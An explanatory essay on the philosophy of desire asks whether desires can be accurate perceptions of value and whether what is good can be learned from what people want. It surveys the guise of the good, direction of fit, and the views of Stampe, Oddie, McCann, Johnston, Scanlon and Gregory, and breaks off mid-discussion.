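# Can desires be accurate perceptions of value, and can we learn what is good from what people want?

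## What would it be for a desire to be accurate?

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. One old family of views holds that to want something is to see it in a good light. Some philosophers take the comparison with sight seriously and hold that when a person wants something, it appears good to them, roughly as a rose appears red. Appearances can mislead, so if desires are appearances, they can be accurate or mistaken, and they may also be fallible signs of what is good. The question matters in ethics and to anyone who tries to work out what is good for people from what they want or choose.

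The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a woman called Nora who wants a cup of tea. Suppose that she has just started a new medicine and that her kettle is old. Whether her desire is satisfied depends on whether the kettle works. Whether its object is good, meaning that drinking tea now would be good on the whole, depends on whether tea reacts badly with the medicine. Whether she believes it would be good depends on how she understood the medicine's leaflet. None of these three facts determines the others, so all eight combinations can occur. For example, she may enjoy a cup that harms her and that she thought harmless, go without a cup that would have done her good, or misread the leaflet and want and drink a harmless cup while believing it bad for her.

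*Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh 2023) defends the standard view, on which a desire that p is satisfied if and only if p obtains. Here p stands for some state of affairs, such as Nora's drinking a cup of tea in the near future. "Satisfied" is a technical term, so how she feels afterwards is irrelevant. But it is difficult to say exactly what p is. Nora might protest that she has not got what she wanted if the tea turns out to be stale or full of arsenic, and few people list such conditions when they say what they want.

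Preference and choice are different again. A preference is comparative, so Nora prefers tea to coffee if she wants tea more. A choice is something she does, and she may choose coffee because her host has already made a pot. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn comparisons into amounts. Suppose Nora ranks tea above cocoa and cocoa above nothing, and does not mind whether she gets cocoa for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of nothing. If tea scores 1 and nothing scores 0, cocoa scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This score measures how much she wants cocoa compared with the other two, not whether cocoa is good for her.

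### What a desire might be

Someone who wants tea will typically go and make some, enjoy the thought of it, think it a good idea and find her mind returning to it. The main theories of desire differ over which of these effects, if any, is essential:

- Action-based theories, the most widely held, say that to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring p about.
- Pleasure-based theories say that it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when p seems to be so and displeasure when it does not.
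- Good-based theories say that it is to represent p as good, either by believing that p is good or because p appears good.
- The attention view, which comes from T. M. Scanlon, says that it is to have one's attention drawn insistently to apparent reasons for p.
- Learning-based theories, such as Timothy Schroeder's, say that it is to use representations of p to drive a kind of unconscious learning from reward.

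There are also philosophers who refuse to pick one feature, and who count a state as a desire if it has enough of them.

Only some of these theories have an obvious place for accuracy. If a desire for tea represents tea as good, it may be inaccurate, because tea may not be good. Similarly, an apparent reason to drink tea may turn out not to be a reason. But on the action-based picture, the desire is just a disposition to do things like put the kettle on, which is neither accurate nor inaccurate. This matters outside philosophy because standard models of decision in economics build on the action-based picture, which its supporters rarely defend in detail, as Lauria and Deonna (2017) point out in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire.

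A supporter of that picture could still bring in a standard from outside. Lauria suggests one in *Desiderative Truth*, on which a desire is correct when the actions that fulfil it have good results. But a desire could meet this standard, and so work well in the way a good corkscrew does, without representing anything correctly.

### Correct and incorrect desires

The guise of the good is the thesis that anyone who desires something represents it as good in some respect. The thesis dates back to Plato and continued through the medieval schools. *The Guise of the Good* (2015), a survey of the current debate, treats it as a claim about action as well as desire. Versions of the thesis differ over what "represents" means. On the desire-as-belief view, Nora, who wants tea, believes that it would be good or that she has a reason to drink it. On the perceptual view, tea appears good to her, whatever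 she believes. Both versions are about Nora's mind, so the thesis could be true even if nothing were good.

Lauria states the usual condition for a desire to be correct: "A desire for p is correct if, and only if, p is good." If p is bad, or neither good nor bad, the desire is incorrect. This condition rests on a distinction that the philosopher Ronald de Sousa drew between the satisfaction of a mental state and its success. The belief that it is raining is both satisfied and correct if it is raining, but with desires the two can differ. A man in Lisbon who wishes he were in Granada has made no mistake, though his desire is unsatisfied. Someone who wants to eat pictures of food, and eats them, has a satisfied desire that still seems to have gone wrong.

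"Good" in this condition covers pleasure, prudence, beauty and knowledge as well as morality. The condition doesn't require anyone to want every good thing, since many good things never cross our minds. A desire can also benefit the person who has it without being accurate. Suppose a demon will punish you unless you want to drink a cup of mud. You have an excellent reason to acquire the desire, but drinking the mud would still be bad. Graham Oddie, who defends the perceptual view in Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), handles such cases by proposing, at a first pass, that representing a thing as good is accurate if and only if the thing is good. Whether accurate representations are worth having is a separate question.

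How much a desire can get wrong depends on how much it presents about its object. If tea appears to Nora only as tasty, and it is tasty, her desire contains no error, even if the tea interferes with her medicine. If the tea appears good on the whole, that interference could make her desire inaccurate.

Correct desires also differ from true beliefs in how they combine. Two true beliefs never contradict each other, so they can always be joined into one true belief. De Sousa's counterexample for desire is a diner who wants shrimp and also wants custard, which would each be good alone but not together. His more serious example is Antigone, who wants to be both loyal to her brother and a good citizen, but can't be both. Both of her desires may be correct. So a conflict between desires, within one person or between two, doesn't prove that one of them is mistaken.

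Lauria thinks the usual condition, that a desire for p is accurate if p is good, counts too many desires as accurate. He describes a boy, Kevin, who has played happily in the park for two hours and throws a tantrum when his father says it is time to go. Lauria argues that more time in the park would be good, but that it is not something that ought to be the case for Kevin to be happy, and that the desire is a mere caprice. He would therefore replace "p is good" with "p ought to be", though he acknowledges that this is the minority position. A defender of the goodness condition could answer that another hour is not good on the whole, once supper and the father's patience are considered.

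### Direction of fit

To many philosophers, the phrase "accurate desire" sounds like a mistake about what desires are, because desires and beliefs differ in their direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, while desires, on the usual account, call for the world to match them. Lauria (2017), in *The "Guise of the Ought-to-Be"*, gives the example of Sam, who believes that it is sunny in London when it is raining. Sam should change his belief. But if he wants it to be sunny, the rain does not give him sufficient reason to drop the desire. As far as satisfying the desire goes, the weather should change, if anything should. Similarly, the fox in the fable who stops wanting the grapes because he cannot reach them has not corrected an error.

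This contrast fits a view of the mind named after David Hume. *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire* describes it as the view that some mental states represent how things are, others motivate, and there are no necessary connections between the two. A person can want something while thinking it good, thinking it bad, or having no opinion. On this view, a desire cannot be accurate, just as the order "Shut the door" can be sensible or obeyed but not true.

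Lauria uses this contrast to object to the view that desires are evaluations. Evaluations are meant to inform us about what is good or bad, so, like beliefs, they should match the facts. If desires were evaluations, they would have the same direction of fit as beliefs, but they seem to have the opposite one.

The best reply comes from a rival of the perceptual view. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory defends the desire-as-belief view, which faces the same objection in a sharper form. He answers that one state can have both directions of fit if it has them towards different propositions. If there were only one proposition, then on finding the tea tin empty, Nora would have to give up the state, as she would a belief that she has tea, and also keep it, as she may a desire for tea. With two propositions, there is no such conflict. Nora's state should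 match the facts about whether tea would be good, so news about the medicine is relevant to it. But the proposition that she drinks tea is one for her to make true, so an empty tin is no reason to stop wanting tea.

A defender of the perceptual view can adapt Gregory's account by replacing "believes" with "appears". *What is the attitude of desire?* offers a suitable version of the guise of the good, on which a desire for p presents it as true that p is good. On this account, the desire can be right or wrong about whether p is good.

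Lauria's own test for direction of fit also helps here. He proposes that a state has the direction of belief when the conditions for its being satisfied and for its being correct are the same, and the direction of desire when they differ. The test works only if desires have conditions of correctness, so calling for a change in the world doesn't prevent a desire from being accurate. But the reply doesn't explain why an appearance of goodness should come with any pressure towards change. Someone can see that an evening at the opera would be good and feel no pull towards it. Lauria complains that simply stipulating the pressure is ad hoc, and a defender of the perceptual view needs to answer him.

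### Appearance, belief and evidence

The perceptual view depends on a difference between how things appear to a person and what that person believes. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards at its ends and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, and it is not irrational to have both the appearance and the belief.

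Oddie holds that value works the same way, and that appearance and belief can each occur without the other. A thing can appear good to someone who does not believe it is, perhaps because he knows he is drunk or biased. A person can also believe a film is good on the word of a reliable critic when nothing about it appeals to her. If Nora trusts the leaflet but still wants the tea, then, as with the lines, tea appears good to her although she does not believe it is. On this view, a desire counts as a perception of value only when conditions are right. Otherwise it is an appearance that may be an illusion.

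Appearances can be evidence, which is information that makes a conclusion more likely to be true. Philosophers call further information that cancels or weakens evidence a defeater. Suppose a rose looks pink to you, but the gardener who planted it tells you that it is a white variety. Her statement is a rebutting defeater because it contradicts your conclusion that the rose is pink. Suppose instead that you notice you are wearing rose-tinted glasses. This is an undercutting defeater. It doesn't show that the rose isn't pink, since pink roses also look pink through tinted glasses, but it makes the rose's appearance weak evidence of its colour.

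If desires are evidence of what is good, that evidence can be challenged in two ways. Suppose Nora wants tea. If a pharmacist tells her that tea reacts with her medicine, that rebuts the thought that tea would be good. If she instead learns that a hypnotist planted her craving an hour ago, the tea may be just as good, but her craving is no longer evidence that it is.

### Wanting things because they are good, or the reverse

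Suppose that Nora wants tea and that tea is good. She may want it because it is good, or her wanting it may be what makes it good.

Value realists hold that some things are good whether or not anyone desires them. On this view, a desire can respond to value as an eye responds to light, but it can also be inaccurate. Others hold that value depends on desire. If wanting a thing were enough to make it good, every desire would be trivially accurate. Most defenders of desire-dependent value add a condition, for instance that the person would still want the thing if she knew the facts. Nora's desire can then be inaccurate, because she would not want the tea if she knew about the medicine. Nihilists think that nothing is good, so they must count every desire as an illusion. Oddie stresses that the perceptual view is compatible with all three positions. The perceptual view alone therefore does not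 settle whether any desire is accurate.

According to *The Tablet of Our Overcomings*, Friedrich Nietzsche reversed the order in another way, holding that we perceive things as good because we desire them, and value them more the harder we have had to strive for them. The Philosophers' Magazine traces the thought to Hume and takes it as an observation about psychology. This differs from the claim that desire makes things good. Tea might be good or bad independently of Nora, and her conviction that it is good might still be a by-product of her thirst. If such convictions generally arise this way, their origin looks like an undercutting defeater for them.

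### From choice to desire, and from desire to value

Observers can see Nora take a packet of tea from the shelf, but they cannot inspect her desires. To learn from her choice what is good for her, they must first infer that she wanted tea, or wanted it more than coffee. Economists call a preference inferred from a choice a revealed preference. The observers must then infer from her desire that tea is good for her.

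The two steps can fail for different reasons. Nora may have been shopping for her brother, or the shop may have run out of coffee, and in either case her choice is poor evidence of what she wanted. How vigorously people act is also an uncertain guide to how much they want something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who wants a child to do well may do more about it when wide awake than when sleepy, without wanting it any less when sleepy. Because of the medicine, an observer could be right about everything Nora wants and still be wrong that the tea would do her good.

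## Why think that desires are appearances of value?

We can learn something about what is good for Nora from the fact that she wants tea only if wanting a thing is connected to its being good. On the perceptual view, the two are connected because to want tea is for tea to appear good. Nobody can confirm this just by examining a desire, so the view's defenders argue for it indirectly. They start from familiar facts about desires, such as that they make sense of what we do, and claim that the best explanation of these facts is that desires are appearances of value.

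### Wanting as a reason

Dennis Stampe gave an influential modern version of the perceptual view in "The Authority of Desire" (1987). He asked how wanting to do something can be a reason for doing it. If someone asks Nora why she is filling the kettle, "I want some tea" is usually a good enough answer. But if a desire is only a disposition to act, as action-based theories say, her answer means only that she is disposed to make tea. That may explain her behaviour, as a spring explains why a door swings shut, but it doesn't count in favour of making tea.

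Stampe also doubted that a disposition to act is enough for desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. He may become disposed to serve that way out of nervousness, though he doesn't want to double-fault. Defenders of action-based theories can reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that the player's belief doesn't have the function of making him double-fault. This reply handles the example, but it doesn't explain how a desire can be a reason.

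Stampe's solution is to treat a desire as something like a perception. When a rose looks red, its look gives a person a reason to believe that it is red, and she doesn't have to infer the look from anything else. Similarly, if tea seems good to Nora, that gives her a reason to drink some, though perhaps a misleading one. The argument has roughly this form:

1. Wanting something can give a person a reason, from her own point of view, to pursue it.
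2. A state can do this only if it represents the thing favourably.
3. A desire is not a belief that the thing is good, because someone can have that belief and not want the thing.
4. So a desire represents its object as good without being a belief, as perceptions represent things without being beliefs.

Stampe argues that desire differs from belief by contrasting two statements. Nora can consistently say that she believes, on her doctor's word, that swimming in cold water would be good for her, although it doesn't seem good to her. But she can't consistently say that she wants to swim, although swimming doesn't seem good to her in any way. Desire therefore appears to be tied to a thing's seeming good rather than to the belief that it is good.

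How much this proves depends on what "seems good" means. If it just means "is wanted", it is trivially true that nobody can want to swim without its seeming good, and we learn nothing from it about what a desire is. If it means something more, a follower of Hume can deny that it is inconsistent to want something that doesn't seem good. A smoker might say that he wants a cigarette though nothing about it seems good to him any more. The contrast does show that the perceptual view can separate desire from belief. But to show that desires represent anything as good, Stampe's defenders need a case in which someone is disposed to act and nothing seems good to him.

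### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's essay "Putting Rationality in its Place" describes a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, calls him Radioman. He just finds himself turning radios on, though he does not think this worthwhile and it serves no purpose he cares about. He feels no discomfort when he can't reach a radio and no satisfaction when he turns one on.

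Radioman's behaviour makes no sense to him. An observer could explain it, perhaps by finding something odd in his brain, but Radioman himself sees nothing good about turning on a radio. Acting on a desire is not usually like this. Someone who crosses the street to look in a bakery window has at least a vague sense of what appeals to her about it. According to *The Guise of the Good*, one of the main attractions of the thesis it is named after is that the thesis treats intentional behaviour as something that makes sense to the person who engages in it.

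McCormack reconstructs the inference by changing the case so that the smooth motion of the dial strikes Radioman as pleasantly satisfying. His action is now intelligible, even if it is still a waste of time. He already had the disposition to turn on radios, so his action must be intelligible because he now sees something in favour of it. On this argument, if desires generally make actions intelligible, they must represent their objects favourably.

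This conclusion is weaker than the perceptual view because it leaves open how a desire represents its object favourably, and an appearance is only one option. In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Alex Gregory argues that Quinn's and Stampe's reasoning better supports the view that desires are beliefs. Another weakness is that Radioman lacks several things at once, including any pleasure from radios, so a supporter of the pleasure-based theory can say that the missing pleasure is why his behaviour makes no sense.

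The argument may also not cover everything people call a desire. In *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins (2008) uses Quinn's contrast to defend an evaluative account of desire, but she limits her claim to what Thomas Nagel called unmotivated desires, which come over us without our having reasoned our way to them. A desire to visit the dentist is usually motivated, since a person has it because she recognises a reason to go. Hawkins also leaves open whether bare thirst and passing whims represent anything as good. If they don't, some of the states that move us are more like Radioman's disposition than they seem.

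### "It is good, but I have no desire for it"

Graham Oddie bases an argument for the perceptual view on an oddity in how people talk about value. Nobody would be puzzled by the remark "The concert is good, but he has no desire to hear it". "The concert is good, but I have no desire to hear it" isn't a contradiction, but it seems to need some explanation. Oddie's book *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005) considers several accounts of this asymmetry. Timothy Chappell sets out and tests these accounts in a review of the book, also titled *Value, Reality and Desire* (2007).

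One account is judgement internalism, the view that nobody sincerely judges a thing good without being drawn to it at least a little. On this view, if I sincerely call the concert good, I must have some desire to hear it, but nothing follows about what someone else wants. However, Oddie, a value realist, worries that internalism leads too easily to expressivism, the view that calling a concert good expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing it.

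Another account, which Oddie calls the merit connection, holds that if something is good, I have a reason to desire it. When I say that the concert is good but that I have no desire to hear it, I imply that I have a reason to desire it and then show that I am ignoring that reason. Saying the same about someone else is not puzzling in this way, since people often overlook their reasons.

Oddie prefers an explanation that runs through experience:

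1. People's beliefs about value characteristically rest on experiences of value, as their beliefs about the colours of roses rest on how roses look.
2. To experience something as good is to desire it.
3. So someone who says that a thing is good normally desires it, and if she denies this, she denies having the usual grounds for what she has just said.
4. What she says about the thing does not normally rest on anyone else's desires, so there is nothing odd in saying that another person does not want it.

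This account lets Oddie keep the attractive part of internalism. An experience of value moves people because it is a desire, but the belief based on it need not move them. He can also explain where knowledge of value comes from without appealing to a special faculty. He holds that this knowledge requires experiences of value, though they are not sufficient for it, and on his account everyone has plenty of them.

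Chappell tests the explanation by going back to the rose. "The rose is red, but it does not seem red to me" is slightly odder than "The rose is red, but it does not seem red to him". But neither is very odd, because everyone knows that strange lighting can hide a rose's colour. Something similar should be true of value. If a friend with excellent taste has told me that the concert is good, I can say that it is good but that I have no desire to hear it, and nobody will be puzzled, because I am relying on my friend's testimony instead of the experience on which such remarks usually rest.

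The concert case supports Oddie's account over its rivals. If calling something good always implied a desire for it, the remark should sound equally odd whether I had heard the orchestra or only heard about it. The merit connection has a similar problem, since I have as much reason to want to hear a concert that a friend tells me is good as one I have judged good myself. Only Oddie's account predicts that how odd the remark sounds will depend on the source of the belief.

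But the asymmetry supports only part of his thesis. It suggests that people who experience a thing as good tend to want it. The perceptual view needs the converse, that whenever people want a thing they experience it as good, and the Radioman argument was meant to show this. It's also unclear whether the experiences in question are always desires. A woman leaving the hall might sensibly say, "That was good, but I have no desire to hear it again", because her judgement rests on having enjoyed the music. Chappell, who has Satan and Iago in mind, suggests that Oddie should perhaps claim only that desiring something is typically experiencing it as good.

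### Desire in place of intellect

Intuitionists in ethics hold that people know some truths about value without inferring them from anything else. Most think we know these truths through the intellect, roughly as we know that two and two make four. Hugh McCann proposed a different source for this knowledge in "Conative Intuitionism", a chapter in a 2011 collection edited by Jill Graper Hernandez. David Kaspar (2012) reports McCann's position and quotes its main claims in *The New Intuitionism*, a review of that collection.

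McCann holds that we first become aware of what is good and right through conation. Philosophers generally use this word for striving and wanting, but McCann uses it more broadly, to cover desire, the feeling of being obliged to do something, enjoyment, and moral satisfaction. So he can say that the woman leaving the concert hall is aware of the music's value even though she no longer wants to hear any.

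McCann writes that "Desire and aversion convey information to us of what is good and bad." When he wants some exercise, he says, exercise presents itself to him as desirable as well as desired. To be desirable, exercise must be worth wanting, and not merely wanted by him. McCann can therefore speak of information, because his desire is partly about the exercise itself and can be right or wrong about it.

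Kaspar sees two points in the proposal's favour. We often seem to learn about the value of things by wanting them. And it is easier to explain why people act on their knowledge of value if they get it from desire. If a person could see with her intellect that exercise is good, as she sees that seven is prime, we would still have to explain why this would move her to exercise, since knowing that seven is prime doesn't move anyone to act. If she learns that exercise is good by wanting to exercise, she already has a motive.

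McCann also concludes that value realism "posits a kind of teleology innate in the world", where teleology is purpose or directedness towards an end. Kaspar calls the claim striking but doesn't spell out the reasoning. It is presumably that a desire to exercise presents exercise as something to pursue, and if such presentations are sometimes accurate, and their accuracy doesn't depend on us, then some things are to be pursued whether or not anyone has adopted them as goals. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to reject either realism or McCann's account of how we know about value.

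Kaspar objects that McCann says we apprehend value in desire but doesn't make clear how this happens or what "apprehension" means. We know a good deal about how a red rose affects the eye, but nothing comparable about how the goodness of exercise might affect a wish to go for a run. Kaspar therefore doubts that McCann has a workable alternative to the usual kind of intuitionism. But Kaspar also says that intuitionists in general have yet to explain how intuitions make contact with the world. Desire is therefore in no worse a position than intellect on this point, though McCann can't claim to have made the contact less mysterious.

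### Feeling as a way of noticing value

Mark Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, discusses in much more detail how desire might reveal value. By "affect" he means being drawn to things or repelled by them. He distinguishes it from emotions, which he thinks usually arise afterwards, and from the arousal of bodily appetites. He is interested in "affective desire", the kind we have when something's appeal strikes us. Philosophers often use "desire" more broadly, for anything that can combine with a belief to explain an action, including whims, habits and compulsions. Johnston thinks these have too little in common for the broad sense to be of much use in describing the mind.

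Johnston is concerned with very specific values, such as the particular way a voice is charming. He compares them to cherry red. Someone who has never seen that shade can repeat what others say about it but can make few judgements of her own. Similarly, he argues, someone who has never been charmed by anything does not know what the various kinds of charm are.

Johnston adapts Quinn's radio case to a man with a strong urge to turn door knobs anticlockwise. The man has no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. As in Quinn's case, the man's behaviour makes no sense to him, but Johnston goes on to ask which of the many missing things explains this.

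Perhaps the man doesn't judge knob-turning worthwhile. Johnston replies with the example of someone who wants to put on weight and judges that he should eat his fifth protein bar of the day. The bar tastes so unpleasant that he can't bring himself to eat it, and not eating it makes sense even though it goes against his judgement. If he forces it down, he may wonder why he is doing so, while still believing that there is something to be said for it. So an action doesn't need a favourable judgement to make sense, and it may lack a certain kind of sense even when the person judges it favourably.

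The pleasure-based theory would suggest that what is missing may be pleasure or relief. Johnston imagines adding an extreme discomfort that turning the knob relieves. He thinks the result would resemble compulsive hand-washing, which is still in an important way unintelligible to the person who does it. This is his least convincing step, because scratching an itch makes sense to most people, and Johnston accepts that a starving person's wish to stop being hungry is entirely intelligible. He has to say that wanting relief differs from wanting the food, or wanting to turn the knob, for what it is.

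The remaining suggestion, from Harry Frankfurt's work on the desires that people identify with, is that the knob-turner doesn't want to have his urge. But the playing of someone who is ruining his life with online chess still makes sense to him because he loves chess, even though he may wish he had no desire to play. And a man who likes to be thought unpredictable might welcome his urge to shout obscenities in meetings and still find the shouting absurd. Johnston concludes that the knob-turner lacks any sense of the appeal of what he is doing.

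Cases in which an activity loses its appeal also support this view. Johnston describes a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time, who begins to hear his own words as if overhearing them in a bus station. His students are interested, and he still believes the course is valuable, but he has to finish the lecture by willpower. Johnston thinks the lecturer has lost more than motivation, because what he is doing no longer makes immediate sense to him.

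Johnston explains why affect makes this difference by comparing it with the senses. Suppose detailed convictions about what is happening in the next room suddenly came into your head, with no images or sounds. You would find them baffling and want some justification for them, at least until they had proved reliable. But if you heard your neighbours through the wall, you would not normally ask why you believed they were at home. Hearing makes the belief intelligible by putting you in touch with what is going on. Johnston concludes that affect makes desire intelligible in the same way, by putting us in touch with what is appealing.

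Johnston's main opponent is the projectivist, who thinks that the world contains no value and that we project our feelings onto it. A projectivist might say that nothing is disgusting in itself, but that evolution favoured disgust at rotting carcasses because it protected our ancestors from infection. Johnston answers that one could equally say that carcasses are disgusting in themselves, and that animals able to detect this did better. He claims that the two stories have the same empirical content. Projectivists will reply that theirs is simpler, since it explains the feeling without the extra property. Johnston argues that if we believed only in what the most basic explanations require, we would also have to give up much that projectivists take for granted, including the life with other animals that their own story describes.

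Johnston also argues that projectivism obscures the difference between the urge to turn knobs and the revulsion most people feel at injuring someone. For a projectivist, each is just a psychological force. But someone who feels this revulsion wants to avoid hurting people even if the feeling later fades. If it began to fade, she would have a reason to try to keep it, whereas the knob-turner has no reason to keep his urge once it fades. A projectivist can point out that people may have desires about their future feelings, but Johnston replies that a desire to keep the urge would be as unintelligible as the urge itself.

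### How a feeling could reveal anything

Kaspar asked McCann how desire apprehends value, and Johnston has at least the outline of an answer. He thinks affect refines the senses and the imagination, much as training does. His example is a gardener who imagines planting cherry laurels next to rhododendrons. Because she cares about how gardens look, she pays closer attention to the imagined border and notices a garish clash. Her general interest then turns into a definite revulsion at that arrangement. If the plants really would clash, her judgement that the arrangement would be garish can be knowledge without being inferred from anything.

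The revulsion that reveals the clash also moves her to avoid it, so she doesn't need a separate motive. This partly answers Lauria's complaint that it is ad hoc to stipulate that an appearance of value comes with a pressure towards change. In Johnston's account, we notice the value by being drawn or repelled.

One of Johnston's own examples casts doubt on the claim that affect is a perception of value. A chess master who has grown tired of the game may still see deeply into a position, and even call it beautiful, without caring about it any more. Johnston says that this ability will eventually fade without the interest that used to direct it. But if the master can see a position's beauty for even a month without being drawn to it, then being drawn to it is not the same as seeing its beauty. Affect might direct people's attention to value, and train them to recognise it, without itself being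 a perception of value.

Johnston doesn't claim that affect is always reliable. Anxiety narrows attention, and a person who is ashamed may hear contempt in a friendly voice. Even accurate affective desires conflict, because there are more good things than anyone can pursue, so no single desire settles what to do. Johnston says that people have to test how things strike them against further experience and action, and that their considered beliefs about value summarize the results. When someone's considered belief conflicts with what she wants at the moment, she should generally follow the belief, because it takes more into account.

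### Where the arguments lead

Contrary to a common picture, Stampe, Oddie, McCann and Johnston all hold that wanting something, or a state close to wanting it, normally comes before judging it good and can give people grounds for that judgment. But they disagree about which states reveal value. Stampe and Oddie identify every desire with an appearance of goodness, and so must deny that Radioman has any desire to turn on radios. McCann also includes enjoyment and felt obligation, so he doesn't have to trace every awareness of value to a desire. Johnston's claim covers only desires in which a person feels a thing's appeal, so he can accept that many things people call desires, such as compulsions and habits, don't reveal value.

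These differences affect how well each view explains the desires of small children. Hawkins describes an objection from David Velleman, who points out that toddlers want things before they have the concept of goodness. If wanting a toy means that the toy appears good, and nothing can appear good to someone without that concept, then a toddler can't want a toy. Hawkins replies that young children have simpler capacities, which she calls proto-concepts, and that these may be enough for desire. Johnston can say that a toy may simply appeal to a toddler, since he thinks that affect reveals appeal before anyone makes a judgement. Stampe and Oddie must explain how a thing can appear good to someone who lacks the concept of goodness.

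All four also face a difficulty that the comparison with seeing a rose tends to hide. A person sees a rose in front of her, but she usually wants things that have not happened yet. McCormack (2022) argues that an experience makes us aware of something only if the character of the experience depends on that thing, and asks how a desire could depend on what is merely possible. He thought existing perceptual accounts had not adequately answered this. Johnston offers part of an answer in the gardener example, holding that she imagines a way the garden might turn out and that this possible arrangement can itself clash. But she has seen laurels and rhododendrons before. Someone who longs for a child or a life in another country may have experienced nothing like it, and in that case the appeal she feels depends on how well she has imagined it.

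## Is a desire an appearance, a belief or a turn of attention?

The arguments for the perceptual view suggest that wanting something involves seeing it in a favourable light. But there are other ways to explain what Radioman lacks when he turns on radios for no reason he can see. Perhaps nothing draws his attention to the merits of turning them on, or perhaps he doesn't believe he has a reason to. Each explanation fits a different account of what a desire is, and so of what would make a desire mistaken.

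### Attention

T. M. Scanlon sets out the attention view in the first chapter of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He illustrates how attention is drawn to apparent reasons with his desire for a new computer. He pores over the computer advertisements in the newspaper every Tuesday and keeps thinking about the features of the latest models, though he judges on reflection that he has no reason to buy one.

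Scanlon's view is close to the perceptual view, since he holds that something can seem to a person to be a reason even when she doesn't believe it is one. But an appearance may be faint or brief, whereas a desire in Scanlon's sense keeps drawing her attention.

On this account, Scanlon's desire for the new machine can go wrong if the machine lacks the feature that attracts him, or if he would never use that feature, so that it gives him no reason to buy. Attention can also mislead someone without presenting anything false. If Scanlon thinks all week about the machine's speed and never about its price, he may get a distorted view of whether to buy it, even if every reason that strikes him is a good one.

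Attention is a poor guide to how much someone wants something. Alex Gregory points out in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* that he wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon sandwiches, though he thinks about bacon sandwiches far more often. Desire also directs attention to things that are not reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. She will notice people discussing the game and chances to learn the score, but these don't count in favour of Ohio State's winning. Scanlon can accept both points, because he claims only that insistent attention of the right kind is enough for a desire, not that every desire involves it.

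Mark Schroeder defends a related account in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). On his view, someone who wants something is disposed to notice facts that help to explain how she could promote it, and these facts tend to prompt her to act. In his example, there will be dancing at a party tonight. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the news strikes Ronnie, but not Bradley, as a point in favour of going. Mark Schroeder adds that the dancing really is a reason for Ronnie to go and not for Bradley, and that the desire that draws Ronnie's attention to the dancing also explains this difference.

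Ronnie therefore has less room for error than Scanlon does. Ronnie is mistaken if the party has no dancing. But if there is dancing, he can hardly be wrong to treat it as a reason to go, because his wanting to dance makes it one. He could still be wrong about how good a reason it is, since on Mark Schroeder's view a reason's weight is not always proportional to the strength of the desire behind it.

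In "Desiring under the Proper Guise" (2019), Michael Milona and Mark Schroeder argue that if desires present their objects favourably at all, they more plausibly present reasons than goodness. They base this on theories of how mental states come to represent one thing rather than another. The party example shows why someone might find the idea attractive. Ronnie's and Bradley's desires differ just as their reasons do, though the party is presumably equally good whoever is thinking about it. A defender of the guise of the good can reply that going would be good for Ronnie and not for Bradley. This reply works, but only by making the goodness that desires present relative to a person, much as reasons are.

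### Belief

On Gregory's version of the desire-as-belief view, a desire is a belief about reasons, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of an action. If Gregory has lost his scarf and thinks this gives him a reason to buy another, he wants to buy one. He need not think he has most reason to buy it, because a weak desire is a belief in a weak reason. McCormack explains that Gregory also requires the belief to have some power to motivate, but does not require it to come with any feeling.

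This makes it easy to say when a desire is mistaken. If the old scarf is hanging in the hall, Gregory has no reason to buy a new one, and his desire is false, as any belief can be. A desire can also be true but unreasonable, for instance if a horoscope leads him to believe that he needs a scarf and he happens to be right.

The obvious objection is that people want things they see no reason for and see reasons for things they don't want. Gregory thinks that Scanlon, who wants a new computer, does see some reason to buy one, since new machines are faster and more fun, and that he would presumably accept one if it were free and no trouble to get. Scanlon's desire is conspicuous but weak, which is why he is unlikely to buy one. Sally knows that she has excellent reasons to give up smoking but carries on. Gregory replies that she would say she'd prefer to stop if we asked her, so she does want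 to stop, but her desire fails to motivate her. He compares desire to beer, which can make people drunk but doesn't always. Tabatha insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist, but when she rings the surgery, she says that she wants an appointment. Gregory suggests that what she doesn't want is the pain.

Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger in the stomach from the desire to eat, in reply to the objection that hunger seems to be a desire nobody reasons their way into. Someone on a religious fast may have the feeling without the desire, and someone who orders pudding for its taste may have the desire without the feeling. Animals are a harder case, because rats seem to want to get away from cats, yet it is odd to credit them with beliefs about reasons. Gregory says we may either allow that rats have very simple beliefs about reasons or say that they have drives rather than desires.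 The perceptual view has the same difficulty with rats as with toddlers.

These replies are consistent, but together they leave much of what people ordinarily call wanting outside Gregory's theory. Whenever someone is pulled towards a thing without seeing any reason for it, he attributes the pull to a feeling, a drive or an excess of motivation. This matters to an observer, who sees Sally light a cigarette and can't tell which of these states moved her.

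### Why it is rational to act on a desire

In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Gregory gives a positive argument for treating desires as beliefs rather than appearances. He imagines Evita, who prefers adventure to beer and beer to caffeine. She can climb in the Alps, tour a brewery or go to a café. If nothing else is at stake, going to the Alps would be rational, and touring the brewery would be more rational than going to the café. The puzzle is why her desires affect how rational each choice is.

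Like Stampe, Gregory thinks that a mere disposition to act can't explain this, since Evita is also disposed to squint in bright light. But he also thinks it isn't enough that adventure appears good to her. Someone who knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal would be irrational to bet that one is longer, even though it looks longer. What it is rational for people to do depends on what they believe, and an appearance matters only if they accept it. Gregory adds that if appearances justify anything directly, they justify beliefs. But "because I want to see it" is a strange answer to "why do you think the film is good?"

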